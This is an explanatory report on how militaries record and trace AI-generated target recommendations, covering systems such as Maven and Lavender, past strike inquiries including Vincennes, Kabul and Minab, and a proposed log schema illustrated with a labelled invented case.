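# Recordkeeping and Traceability Rules for AI Target Recommendations

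## What is an algorithmic target recommendation, and what records does it leave?

An algorithmic target recommendation is software output that proposes a person, object or place as a target for attack, or ranks such proposals. It comes from an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to use force to people. The United States has used such systems in its 2026 war with Iran, and press accounts describe the use of others in Gaza and in the Russia–Ukraine war. Some legislators and civilian-protection advocates want armed forces to record, for each recommendation, the exact version of the model, the data it used, the confidence score it gave, who reviewed the recommendation and what that person did next. The records would inform a military's reviews of its own operations, inquiries into civilian casualties and, in the worst cases, war-crimes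 investigations.

These systems differ from autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without further human input once somebody activates them. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, separate the two by how harm comes about. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher may fire on the bus. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it. A useful record therefore needs both the system's output and the person's response. Autonomous weapons also operate only during the execution of the mission, whereas decision-support systems are used throughout the planning, so their traces are spread across several offices and sometimes several weeks.

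### One target, from detection to damage assessment

The American targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives and priorities. Staff develop and prioritise targets, then work out which weapons and units could have the desired effect on them. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. Deliberate targeting follows this cycle on a schedule, for targets planners already know about. Dynamic targeting handles targets that emerge during current operations, usually within 24 hours, so the same work must be done in much less time.

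Suppose a drone films a truck that might be carrying a missile launcher. The steps in this invented example follow public descriptions of the American system, chiefly *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. A computer-vision model scans the video, finds the truck and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The model measures how closely the shape matches things that people labelled "launcher" in its training data, rather than checking it against a definition, and can express the match as a confidence score. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, gives an example in which a user might see an "85% confidence prediction" that a vehicle is an enemy tank, along with advice to strike it with long-range artillery.

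That 85% doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right 85 times in 100. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snowfall, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Maven has improved a lot since then. But a model's score doesn't necessarily fall when bad weather reduces its accuracy, so the score is hard to interpret later unless the conditions and model version are recorded with it.

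The next step is data fusion. The software looks for the same truck in other sources, such as a satellite radar image or an intercepted radio call, and puts everything on one map. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. An error in any of them can carry over into later steps.

Once an analyst accepts the label, the truck becomes a candidate target. Under the manual, the commanders of the air, land and naval components nominate targets, and the joint commander, or a delegate, approves a single prioritised list. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists detection, validation, nomination and prioritisation among the jobs that AI can now help with, which covers most of this stage. The software's ranking deserves more attention than it gets, because it affects what happens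 even though nobody approved it. If the software puts the truck fourth out of sixty, reviewers who start at the top will reach it early, while they are still fresh.

Someone then has to choose a weapon. A Maven algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could hit the truck, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This is advice about how to strike the truck, not a recommendation to make it a target, though in practice both appear on the same screen. Around this point, staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and a military lawyer advises the commander. If the commander approves, the operator can order the strike from the same interface and watch the result through drone or satellite feeds, which analysts then use to judge the damage.

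AI can be used in nearly every step before the decision, and Holland Michel worries about how this affects the decision itself. People once checked each stage, but one system can now combine several analyses into a single output, leaving the human to approve or reject the whole.

### Maven, the Gospel and Lavender

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the main American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. A Pentagon official told a conference that the system had over 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

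The name Maven covers many different pieces of software, which complicates recordkeeping. Vision models find objects, and a separate algorithm ranks strike assets. Outside companies' detectors can also feed in their results. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer analysts' questions and suggest next steps. Anthropic's Claude initially filled this last role. After a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Claude, and by June 2026 a Pentagon official was describing a government version of xAI's Grok at work inside Maven. A strike file containing only the statement "Maven recommended this target" would therefore not identify which model made the recommendation, and that model could differ between February and June.

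According to press accounts, Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and disputes that it is a list of people to attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, conclude from the reporting that the Israeli systems played a growing part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. According to reporting cited by Just Security, operators often treated Lavender's output as if a human had made the decision, and some accounts describe very short reviews.

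Scoring people this way predates both systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly ran machine learning over Pakistani mobile-phone records and gave high scores to suspected terrorist couriers. The scores could inform drone strikes, though they were probably only one of several inputs.

### The records that targeting already produces

Targeting involved extensive paperwork long before AI. Teaching slides from the ISMLLW (2018), a society for military law, include a sample entry for a headquarters target in a fictional exercise set in Tripoli. The entry lists a target number, a description, a weapon (a Mk-82 bomb) and a desired effect ("neutralize"). It gives the collateral-damage level as 5, the level at which staff must estimate casualties, followed by "D:250, N:12". These are presumably the expected casualties by day and by night,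 since the entry also restricts the attack to night-time. It also lists human sources and intercepted signals as the kinds of intelligence behind the target.

The slide records a lot that an investigator could use, but the entry has no field for software. A second sample, for a barracks, gives its source as "IMINT" (imagery intelligence). That label would be the same whether a person or a model had spotted the barracks in the image.

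More detailed records support an entry like this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) make the major regional commands responsible for maintaining target lists and coordinating the production of electronic target folders, which gather the intelligence on each target. The standards also describe a shared intelligence database in which organisations hold producer codes, and only accounts with the right code can create or change certain validated records. The American system could therefore already link a piece of target intelligence to the organisation that vouched for it. But the codes belong to organisations and user accounts, which is unsurprising because the standards came out a year before Project Maven began. If a model made the first detection, the record would presumably be entered under the code of whoever accepted it.

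The table sets out the usual records. Formats and habits differ between forces, and some units will log more than the last column suggests.

| Record | Who makes it | What it holds | What it tends to omit about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target folder and list entry | Intelligence and targeting staff | The target's identity, location and function, and the reason for striking it | Whether a model proposed the target, which version, and with what score |
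| Chat messages | Analysts, operators and controllers during the operation | Requests, warnings and clearances, with times | Anything on the screen that nobody typed out |
| Drone video | The aircraft's camera; its crew or an intelligence unit keeps the file | What the camera saw | The boxes and labels on the analyst's display, if only the raw footage survives |
| Collateral-damage estimate | Targeting staff | Expected civilian harm for a given weapon and aim point | Which of the inputs came from a model |
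| Legal advice | The commander's military lawyer | A view on the law of war and the rules of engagement | Whether the lawyer saw the underlying data or only the finished recommendation |
| Strike log or mission report | The unit that fired, or its operations centre | Weapon, time, place and immediate result | How the target reached the unit in the first place |
| Damage assessment | Intelligence staff | Physical effect on the target | Whether the original recommendation was correct |

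The last column has gaps because the people filling in these records were documenting their own work. The lawyer records the advice given and the pilot reports the bomb dropped, but nobody in the chain is responsible for recording what the model did.

Moving targeting work onto one platform could make recordkeeping better or worse. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the old process to Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). Analysts worked with slides and fragmented systems, switching between eight disconnected screens. This was slow, but moving a target from one system to the next would often have left a record, such as a slide or a message asking a colleague to take a look. Maven removes those hand-offs. It could also keep a far more complete record than the slides did by logging every click, if someone has turned logging on and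 keeps the results.

### Logs, explanations and public disclosure

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system and its users did. For the truck, it might show that a specific model version produced the label "launcher" with a score of 0.85 at 14:02:10, and that a specific analyst opened the recommendation at 14:02:31 and approved it at 14:03:05. The log could be accurate and still not include the reason the model scored the truck at 0.85 instead of 0.40.

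Explaining why a system recommended a target is much harder for machine-learning systems than for older decision-support software. The older software follows rules that programmers wrote, so an engineer can read the rules and see how they produced the output. A machine-learning model builds its own rules from examples, often in a form that neither its users nor its makers can read. Records still seem useful despite this opacity, though some critics treat them as pointless. A model that nobody understands can still have complete and reliable logs, which would show whether the analyst opened the video or whether the data was three years old. A fluent explanation that a language model writes after the event is no substitute for a log, because it may not match what the system did.

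Traceability, which people also confuse with transparency, is the ability to follow a decision back through the people, software and data that produced it. Transparency is whether the public can see any of this. A military could have traceability without transparency if it recorded every step but let only cleared investigators see the records. Some of what the Pentagon has published about Maven is closer to transparency without traceability. In a court statement, Stanley disclosed that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on its top-secret network. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and Air Force Times puts the daily total at up to six million pages. The disclosure gives the public a sense of how heavily a classified system is used, but it doesn't help anyone trace a particular strike.

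### The pace of the Iran war

The volume of recommendations now matters so much because of the war that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. A strike in the same period hit an elementary school in Minab, but nobody has publicly attributed that strike to an AI error. Stanley puts the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

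In June 2026, Stanley gave a sworn statement supporting the Justice Department's effort to dismiss a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. The statement credits Grok with helping to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". It was meant to show how valuable xAI is to the military, and Stanley did not say how operators had used Grok, so the figure can't be taken as 2,000 recommendations by Grok.

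Dividing time by targets gives these averages:

- 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds.
- 2,000 targets in 96 hours is one every 173 seconds, or just under three minutes.
- 13,000 targets in 38 days is one every 253 seconds, a little over four minutes.

The first line gives an average interval of 86 seconds between targets. The review time per target can be different, mainly because people work in parallel. If R reviewers share N targets over T hours, each target can get R × T / N hours of combined work. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, an American corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the output of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the older cell had more than 2,000. For 1,000 targets in a day, with everyone working all 24 hours, 20 people could give each target about 29 minutes and 2,000 people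 could give each one 48 hours, although the average interval between targets is 86 seconds in both cases.

Planners may have developed and approved many of the first day's targets weeks or months before the war, in which case the review happened outside the 24 hours. But the count covers only targets that forces struck, and reviewers also spend time on recommendations they reject, which would leave less time for each. If one commander had to approve every target that same day, that person could have spent at most 86 seconds on each, on average.

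The published strike totals are consistent with either careful review or hardly any. The former officials in O'Connor's account suspect that the humans may be unable to keep up, and they could well be right. Finding out would require records of when a reviewer opened the recommendation for each target and when the reviewer decided.

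## What have past strike inquiries shown about lost and surviving records?

### The Vincennes tapes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and saved its data on tape, so the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's recollections with the recorded data.

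The crew's recollections and the tapes differed on the facts that had persuaded the captain to fire. Crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship, but the tapes showed it climbing continuously from take-off until the missiles hit. Crew members had also reported a transponder signal that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, while the tapes showed only the airliner's civilian code. Fogarty's report suggested that the false signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had probably left his identification equipment set on the airfield there. Fogarty's only explanation for the imagined descent was psychological, and he cited "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data".

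The inquiry could not have learned much more from the tapes. They recorded the altitude that the radar measured, but not whether the operator who had to read it off a small display misread it or never looked. Still, without the tapes the inquiry would have had to weigh one set of memories against another. More than one member of the crew had reported that the airliner was descending, while David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, which had also tracked the airliner, later said publicly that it was climbing and posed no threat.

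### Hawija, Baghuz and Kabul

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State built car bombs. The explosives inside went off and wrecked the surrounding district. The Dutch government estimates that about 70 people died, including civilians and fighters, while researchers who later interviewed residents counted at least 85 civilian deaths. The Dutch public did not learn that the aircraft were Dutch until journalists reported it in 2019.

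A commission under the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported on the strike in January 2025. It was able to trace the decision through surviving records, which showed how heavily the Netherlands had relied on American intelligence that it could not check. The coalition's standard method for estimating civilian harm left out secondary explosions, which killed most of the victims, so staff could complete the estimate correctly without recording that risk.

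The commission worked without the aircraft's footage, which the Defence Ministry believed it had lost. Later in 2025, the ministry found footage of the strike. The ministry seems to have failed more at indexing its footage than at storing it. With a dated inventory of what the air force had saved and deleted, the commission would have known where to look, or at least whether to keep looking.

Records of the strike at Baghuz, Syria, were plentiful from the start. On 18 March 2019, American aircraft bombed a group of people there during the last battle for Islamic State's territory. A drone filmed the scene, and analysts watching from an air base in Qatar discussed it in a secure chat. One of them typed that the bomb had just hit 50 women and children, according to the New York Times, which broke the story in 2021. An Air Force lawyer told the units involved to preserve the video and other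 evidence. This was in effect a legal hold, an order to stop deleting records that an investigation may need.

The evidence survived, but the reporting system still failed. General Michael Garrett reviewed the case in 2022 and found that several levels of command had broken the military's own rules on reporting civilian casualties, which caused long delays. He found no violation of the law of war and no intent to conceal, and concluded that the strike had killed 52 fighters and 4 civilians. Central Command had earlier told the Times that about 80 people died, and that it could not say whether 60 of them were fighters or civilians. Video can show roughly how many people were in a field, but it is much less useful for telling which of them were fighting. What viewers could see also depended on their feed, and the unit that called in the strike reportedly had a lower-definition one than the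 analysts in Qatar.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 also left good video. An American drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours and then fired a missile at it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, died with nine members of his family, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the footage and found a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though he said a viewer could easily miss this in real time. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no breach of the law. He could use the footage to check what the analysts could have seen, but he had to rely on interviews to learn why they read an aid worker's errands as preparations for an attack.

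Said's full report stayed classified. The New York Times had to sue for records, and in 2023 it obtained 66 partly redacted pages from Central Command's own investigation. They showed that analysts had reported within minutes of the strike that it might have killed civilians, and had assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. These internal records were more accurate than Central Command's first public statement that day, which said it had no indications of civilian casualties.

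Few strikes are investigated this closely. *In Search of Answers* (2020), a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, reviewed 228 American military investigations and found that investigators had visited the site in 16% of them. Azmat Khan of the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of alleged civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State, and none recorded a finding of wrongdoing. A reviewer who never visits the site has to rely mostly on aerial video and strike logs, so the inquiry is likely to miss whatever those records leave out.

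The Pentagon sometimes acknowledges large civilian death tolls. In *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), Airwars, a non-profit group that documents civilian harm from air strikes, describes a report, required by Congress, that acknowledged more than 140 civilian deaths from two strikes in Yemen in 2025. But US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments for Somalia in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The military had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the end of November.

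### Barisha and the strikes of February 2024

With AI, investigators also have to establish whether software first suggested the target to a person, a question that did not arise in these earlier inquiries. The public waited about seven years to learn the answer for one 2019 strike.

In October of that year, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm labourer named Barakat, on his way home from an olive press, lost his right arm, and two friends travelling with him died. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after reporting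 by the American broadcaster NPR. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

It isn't clear whether either review covered the software. If so, the reviewers may have found nothing wrong with it, because there was a vehicle on that road. The attack also depended on a judgement that the people inside were a threat, and the public still doesn't know what the commander saw on screen or how the software had labelled the detection. An investigator who had only the model's output could mark it as correct and learn almost nothing about why two men died.

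The military was more open about its strikes of 2–3 February 2024, when it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. Airwars calls this the first time the American military publicly declared such use in individual strikes. Moore also said a person checked the result of every step that used AI. The Iraqi government said the attacks had hit civilian sites and members of its security forces.

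Airwars and the Independent, a British newspaper, investigated the death of one man, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in those strikes. Moore's statement is of limited use to such an inquiry because it links Maven only to the night's target list as a whole. A model may have flagged the place where al-Rawi died, or planners may have known about that site for years and used Maven only for others. If people checked every AI step, as Moore said, those checks may have left records that could show which is true. The Pentagon rarely discloses which of its strikes used AI.

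### The Somalia study

Without strike-by-strike disclosures, Shabibi tried to assess Maven's effect indirectly. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Manson reports that Maven's software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by American special forces. The study, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row and the multiples, which are calculated by dividing those figures.

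| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About × 1.4 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 or so. The apparent change in rate, from one in seven strikes (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could easily have arisen by chance.

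The larger difficulty is that other things changed too. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules requiring American forces to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths even without Maven. Shabibi names all of them, but also points out that Maven was meant partly to find more targets faster, so a rise in strikes would be expected if it worked. Because both explanations predict the same increase, the data can't distinguish between them.

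For want of records, the study had to infer a good deal:

- It could not sort strikes by whether Maven had contributed, because that information is classified. Every strike after December 2017 falls into the "after" group, including any that Maven never touched.
- The starting date rests on Manson's reporting, since the military has published no record of when units began to use the software.
- Some of the strikes are alleged, and Airwars had to attribute them to the United States from outside evidence.
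- The accuracy of the models in Somalia is unknown. Manson reports that early versions detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. But the developers had trained those models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there.

The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), suggests that AI caused the increase. The narrower point in its subheading, that there is no evidence for the advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm, is better supported and seems right. The same figures are not good evidence that Maven increased harm either. According to the article, it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role while the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. A Palantir spokesperson replied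 that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

### The Minab school

The Minab strike has produced the most detailed account so far of how targeting failed in a campaign that used AI heavily, though nearly all of it comes from leaks. On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. By June, the United States had not formally admitted causing the harm, and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

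The school building had once been part of that base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2018, the images also showed painted walls and a football pitch. Officers at U.S. Central Command created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings.

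One American analyst did notice the change and flagged it in a 2019 note, but nobody acted on it, according to The Decoder, which cites a Los Angeles Times article. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which retells Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, adds that the analyst had entered the note in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. The government had therefore held the correct information for about seven years, in a place where the people choosing targets would not see it.

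Officers had another chance to catch the error, because they are supposed to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against newer material from the agency that handles satellite imagery, according to The New York Times (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images. After deep staff cuts, no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

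The most recent reports Just Security had seen suggested that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. This would be more damaging than a lost note, and is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If no warning reached the commanders, the main failure was in how the databases were connected. Going ahead despite a warning would be a much more serious failure, and mainly the commanders' own. The published accounts don't say what the warnings were, who received them or whether they concerned this site.

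No public evidence shows that an AI model proposed the school as a target. The Pentagon did rely on Maven in the wider campaign to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). But American databases had listed the Minab compound as a military site for years, so planners did not need an algorithm to find it.

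A better-supported worry is that people relied on the software to catch their mistakes. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site and a compressed timetable, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab file. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

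Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than the article, which describes several failures that compounded one another. Semafor's sources blame humans. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because trusting software to do a check it doesn't do is a human error. Whether staff made that error in the Minab strike depends partly on which checks the version of Maven running on 28 February could perform. Palantir's later additions suggest that this version lacked at least some of them.

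Officials have said little about AI's role. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the pending investigation. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Members of Congress who oversee the military didn't seem to know much more than the public. According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes, and that he wasn't seeking that information because he was too busy.

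The investigation has been close to finished since at least 19 May, when the head of Central Command said it was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July an American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck, according to a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

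CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, although investigators had been interviewing service members since March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Such delays can weaken the evidence, because memories fade and systems may delete old data on a schedule. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before 3 November. No release had been reported by early December.

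### What better logs would have settled

The small fact missing for Barisha, the February 2024 strikes and Somalia is whether a model had flagged the target and, if so, which version. If every strike record included this, the Pentagon could say whether AI had a part in al-Rawi's death. Researchers with access could compare strikes in Somalia that used Maven with strikes from the same months, under the same rules, that didn't. The comparison could still mislead if units used Maven mainly for difficult cases, but it would be far better than comparing one pair of years with another.

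In 2018, a yes-or-no field for whether Maven was used would have been enough. It would be less useful now because Maven handles so much of the targeting process that the answer would nearly always be yes. For Minab, more useful entries would record whether Maven ranked the site or only displayed it, how old the underlying intelligence was, and whether any warning appeared and who dismissed it. Those entries could show whether a note was lost or a warning was bypassed, which leaks have not established.

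The same log would probably contain no trace of the 2019 note, since the analyst wrote it in an unconnected system. The log would show the wrong classification and the name of whoever accepted it. Investigators would still have to search other databases to learn that somebody in the government had known the classification was wrong. Similarly, a perfect log of the Hawija harm estimate would show staff correctly following a method that ignored secondary explosions.

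More logging would also do little to show what people noticed. A modern record of the Kabul strike could show which analysts had the video open during the two minutes when the child was visible, and Fogarty would have learned something from a record of which readings each operator called up on the Vincennes. But in both cases the investigator would still have to ask people what they noticed, and weigh their answers knowing they had good reason to remember events in their own favour.

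A targeting system does not record how many people a strike killed or who they were. For Minab, Airwars worked through dozens of sources and rebuilt family trees to match siblings and parents. Iran's local prosecutor needed DNA tests to identify many of the victims. A military that wants to know whom it killed has to collect that kind of evidence too, however good its logs are.

An inquiry's findings also have to be released. The Pentagon published Fogarty's report less than seven weeks after the Vincennes fired, even though the case badly embarrassed the Navy. More than nine months after Minab, the families still have no official account of why the missiles hit the school.

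## What must be recorded to reconstruct one recommendation?

A useful record of a target recommendation lets someone who wasn't present work out what the software received, what it proposed, and what people saw and did before the strike. Most log formats hold only part of this. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveys more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and finds none that covers the model, the rules around it, the connected systems and the human oversight together. It proposes a schema meant to cover all four. For military systems, The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes recording at least what the system observed and how confident it was, the options it scored, and the model version in use at the time.

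The list below combines those two proposals and adds what an investigator of an air strike would also want.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exactly which software produced this? |
| Settings and thresholds | What had people told the software to look for, show and hide? |
| Inputs, with source and age | What information did the model receive, and how old was it? |
| Output and confidence score | What did the model propose, and how strongly did it favour it? |
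| Rejected alternatives | What else did the model score, and how close did it come? |
| Screen contents | What could the reviewer see, including any warnings? |
| Reviewer's identity and authority | Who decided, and did they have the power to? |
| Reviewer's actions and times | What did they open, for how long, and what did they do? |
| Reviewer's reasons | Why did they approve, change or reject it? |
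| Link to the legal advice | What did the lawyer see and advise? |
| Link to the strike and its result | What happened, and was the recommendation right? |

The record needs a separate field for settings because users can change them without changing the model. Palantir's software can check a target's surroundings for protected sites, and the user picks the search radius, the data sets and the number of checks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Two officers running the same model version could therefore see different warnings about the same building.

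The record should also list the checks that nobody ran. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone started this step before the strikes on Iran. A log should mark such a check "not run", because an empty box could mean either that staff skipped the check or that the system failed to log it.

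The record should also include the system's approved purpose alongside its settings. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) points out that operators' experiments turned Maven from a video tool into a targeting tool. A legal review of Maven as a video tool may not cover its use for targeting.

Inputs are hard to log because the last model in a chain often works from the output of other models. In *Data and Decision Traceability for the Welder's Arc*, Latif, Pratti and Bagchi (2025) describe an American prototype that assesses whether objects in orbit are hostile and recommends responses. It has seven subsystems, and the operator sees only the final recommendation. They propose giving every message between subsystems an ID and listing in it the IDs of the messages it was based on. An engineer can then trace a bad recommendation back to the first wrong output. This works only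 if every algorithm uses the shared message system.

*Brain API* (2026) gives some evidence that recording rejected alternatives is useful. It compares a full record of a software decision with an ordinary log that holds one proposal and one verdict, using six questions an auditor might ask. The full record contained answers to all six questions, and the ordinary log to two. The same people designed the record and chose the questions, so the result probably overstates the design's advantage. Still, a log with only one proposal clearly can't show which option ranked second.

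The record needs more than one timestamp to show how long a review took. Solozobov's schema has a field for the time between the system's output and the person's response, but a recommendation could wait in a queue for an hour and then be reviewed for ten seconds. Investigators also need to know when the reviewer opened the recommendation and which parts they looked at. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns about shortened time for checking targets and about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

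### A filled-in record

In this invented case, a model called SiteRank proposes a building on a harbour road as a naval supply depot. The navy left in 2020 and a clinic moved in a year later, but the target database still lists the building as a depot.

| Field | Entry | What investigators would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | SiteRank 4.2, installed 3 May 2026 | Which other recommendations might share the fault |
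| Settings and thresholds | Show sites scoring 0.80 or more. Warn about entries older than 10 years (user T-31 raised this from 2 years on 11 May) | Why no warning appeared |
| Inputs | Database entry "naval supply depot", last checked March 2018. Satellite image of 9 May 2026, used to match the roof outline. Radio intercept from 400 metres away, 10 May 2026 | The fault itself: the label came from an eight-year-old entry |
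| Output and score | "Military depot", 0.91, ranked 7th of 212 | Whether a model proposed the building at all |
| Alternatives | "Disused" 0.05, "civilian use" 0.04 | Whether the model had nearly chosen another label |
| Screen | Label, score and new image. Date of the database entry on a second tab. No warning | Whether reviewers could see the date without looking for it |
| Identity and authority | Analyst A-12, who may nominate targets. Colonel C-03, who may approve them | Whether the right people decided |
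| Actions and times | 12 May: A-12 opened it at 06:14:20 and accepted at 06:15:05. C-03 opened it at 07:40:10 and approved at 07:41:00. Neither opened the second tab | How long each looked, and that neither saw the date |
| Reasons | A-12: "Known depot, confirmed by new image." C-03: "Approved as nominated." | The analyst's mistaken belief that the image was confirmation |
| Legal advice | Lawyer L-07 saw a one-page summary and had no objection to striking a depot | That the lawyer never saw the entry's age |
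| Strike and result | Struck at 09:32, building destroyed. Added 15 May: the building had been a clinic since 2021 | That the recommendation was wrong |

The fault appears in the inputs row, and other rows show why nobody caught it. The analyst thought the new satellite image supported the database entry, but the software had used the image only to match the outline of the roof, which didn't change when the clinic moved in. The only information about the building's use came from the eight-year-old entry and a radio intercept that could have come from anywhere nearby.

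The last row has a later addition because the truth became known three days after the strike. Under Solozobov's design, such additions go into a new record linked to the old one, so the original stays unedited. But his schema requires only ten fields for every decision, and they include neither the inputs nor the confidence score. From those ten alone, an investigator would learn when the software produced a recommendation but not why it was wrong. Solozobov's design keeps fuller records for high-stakes decisions, and a proposal to bomb a building belongs among them.

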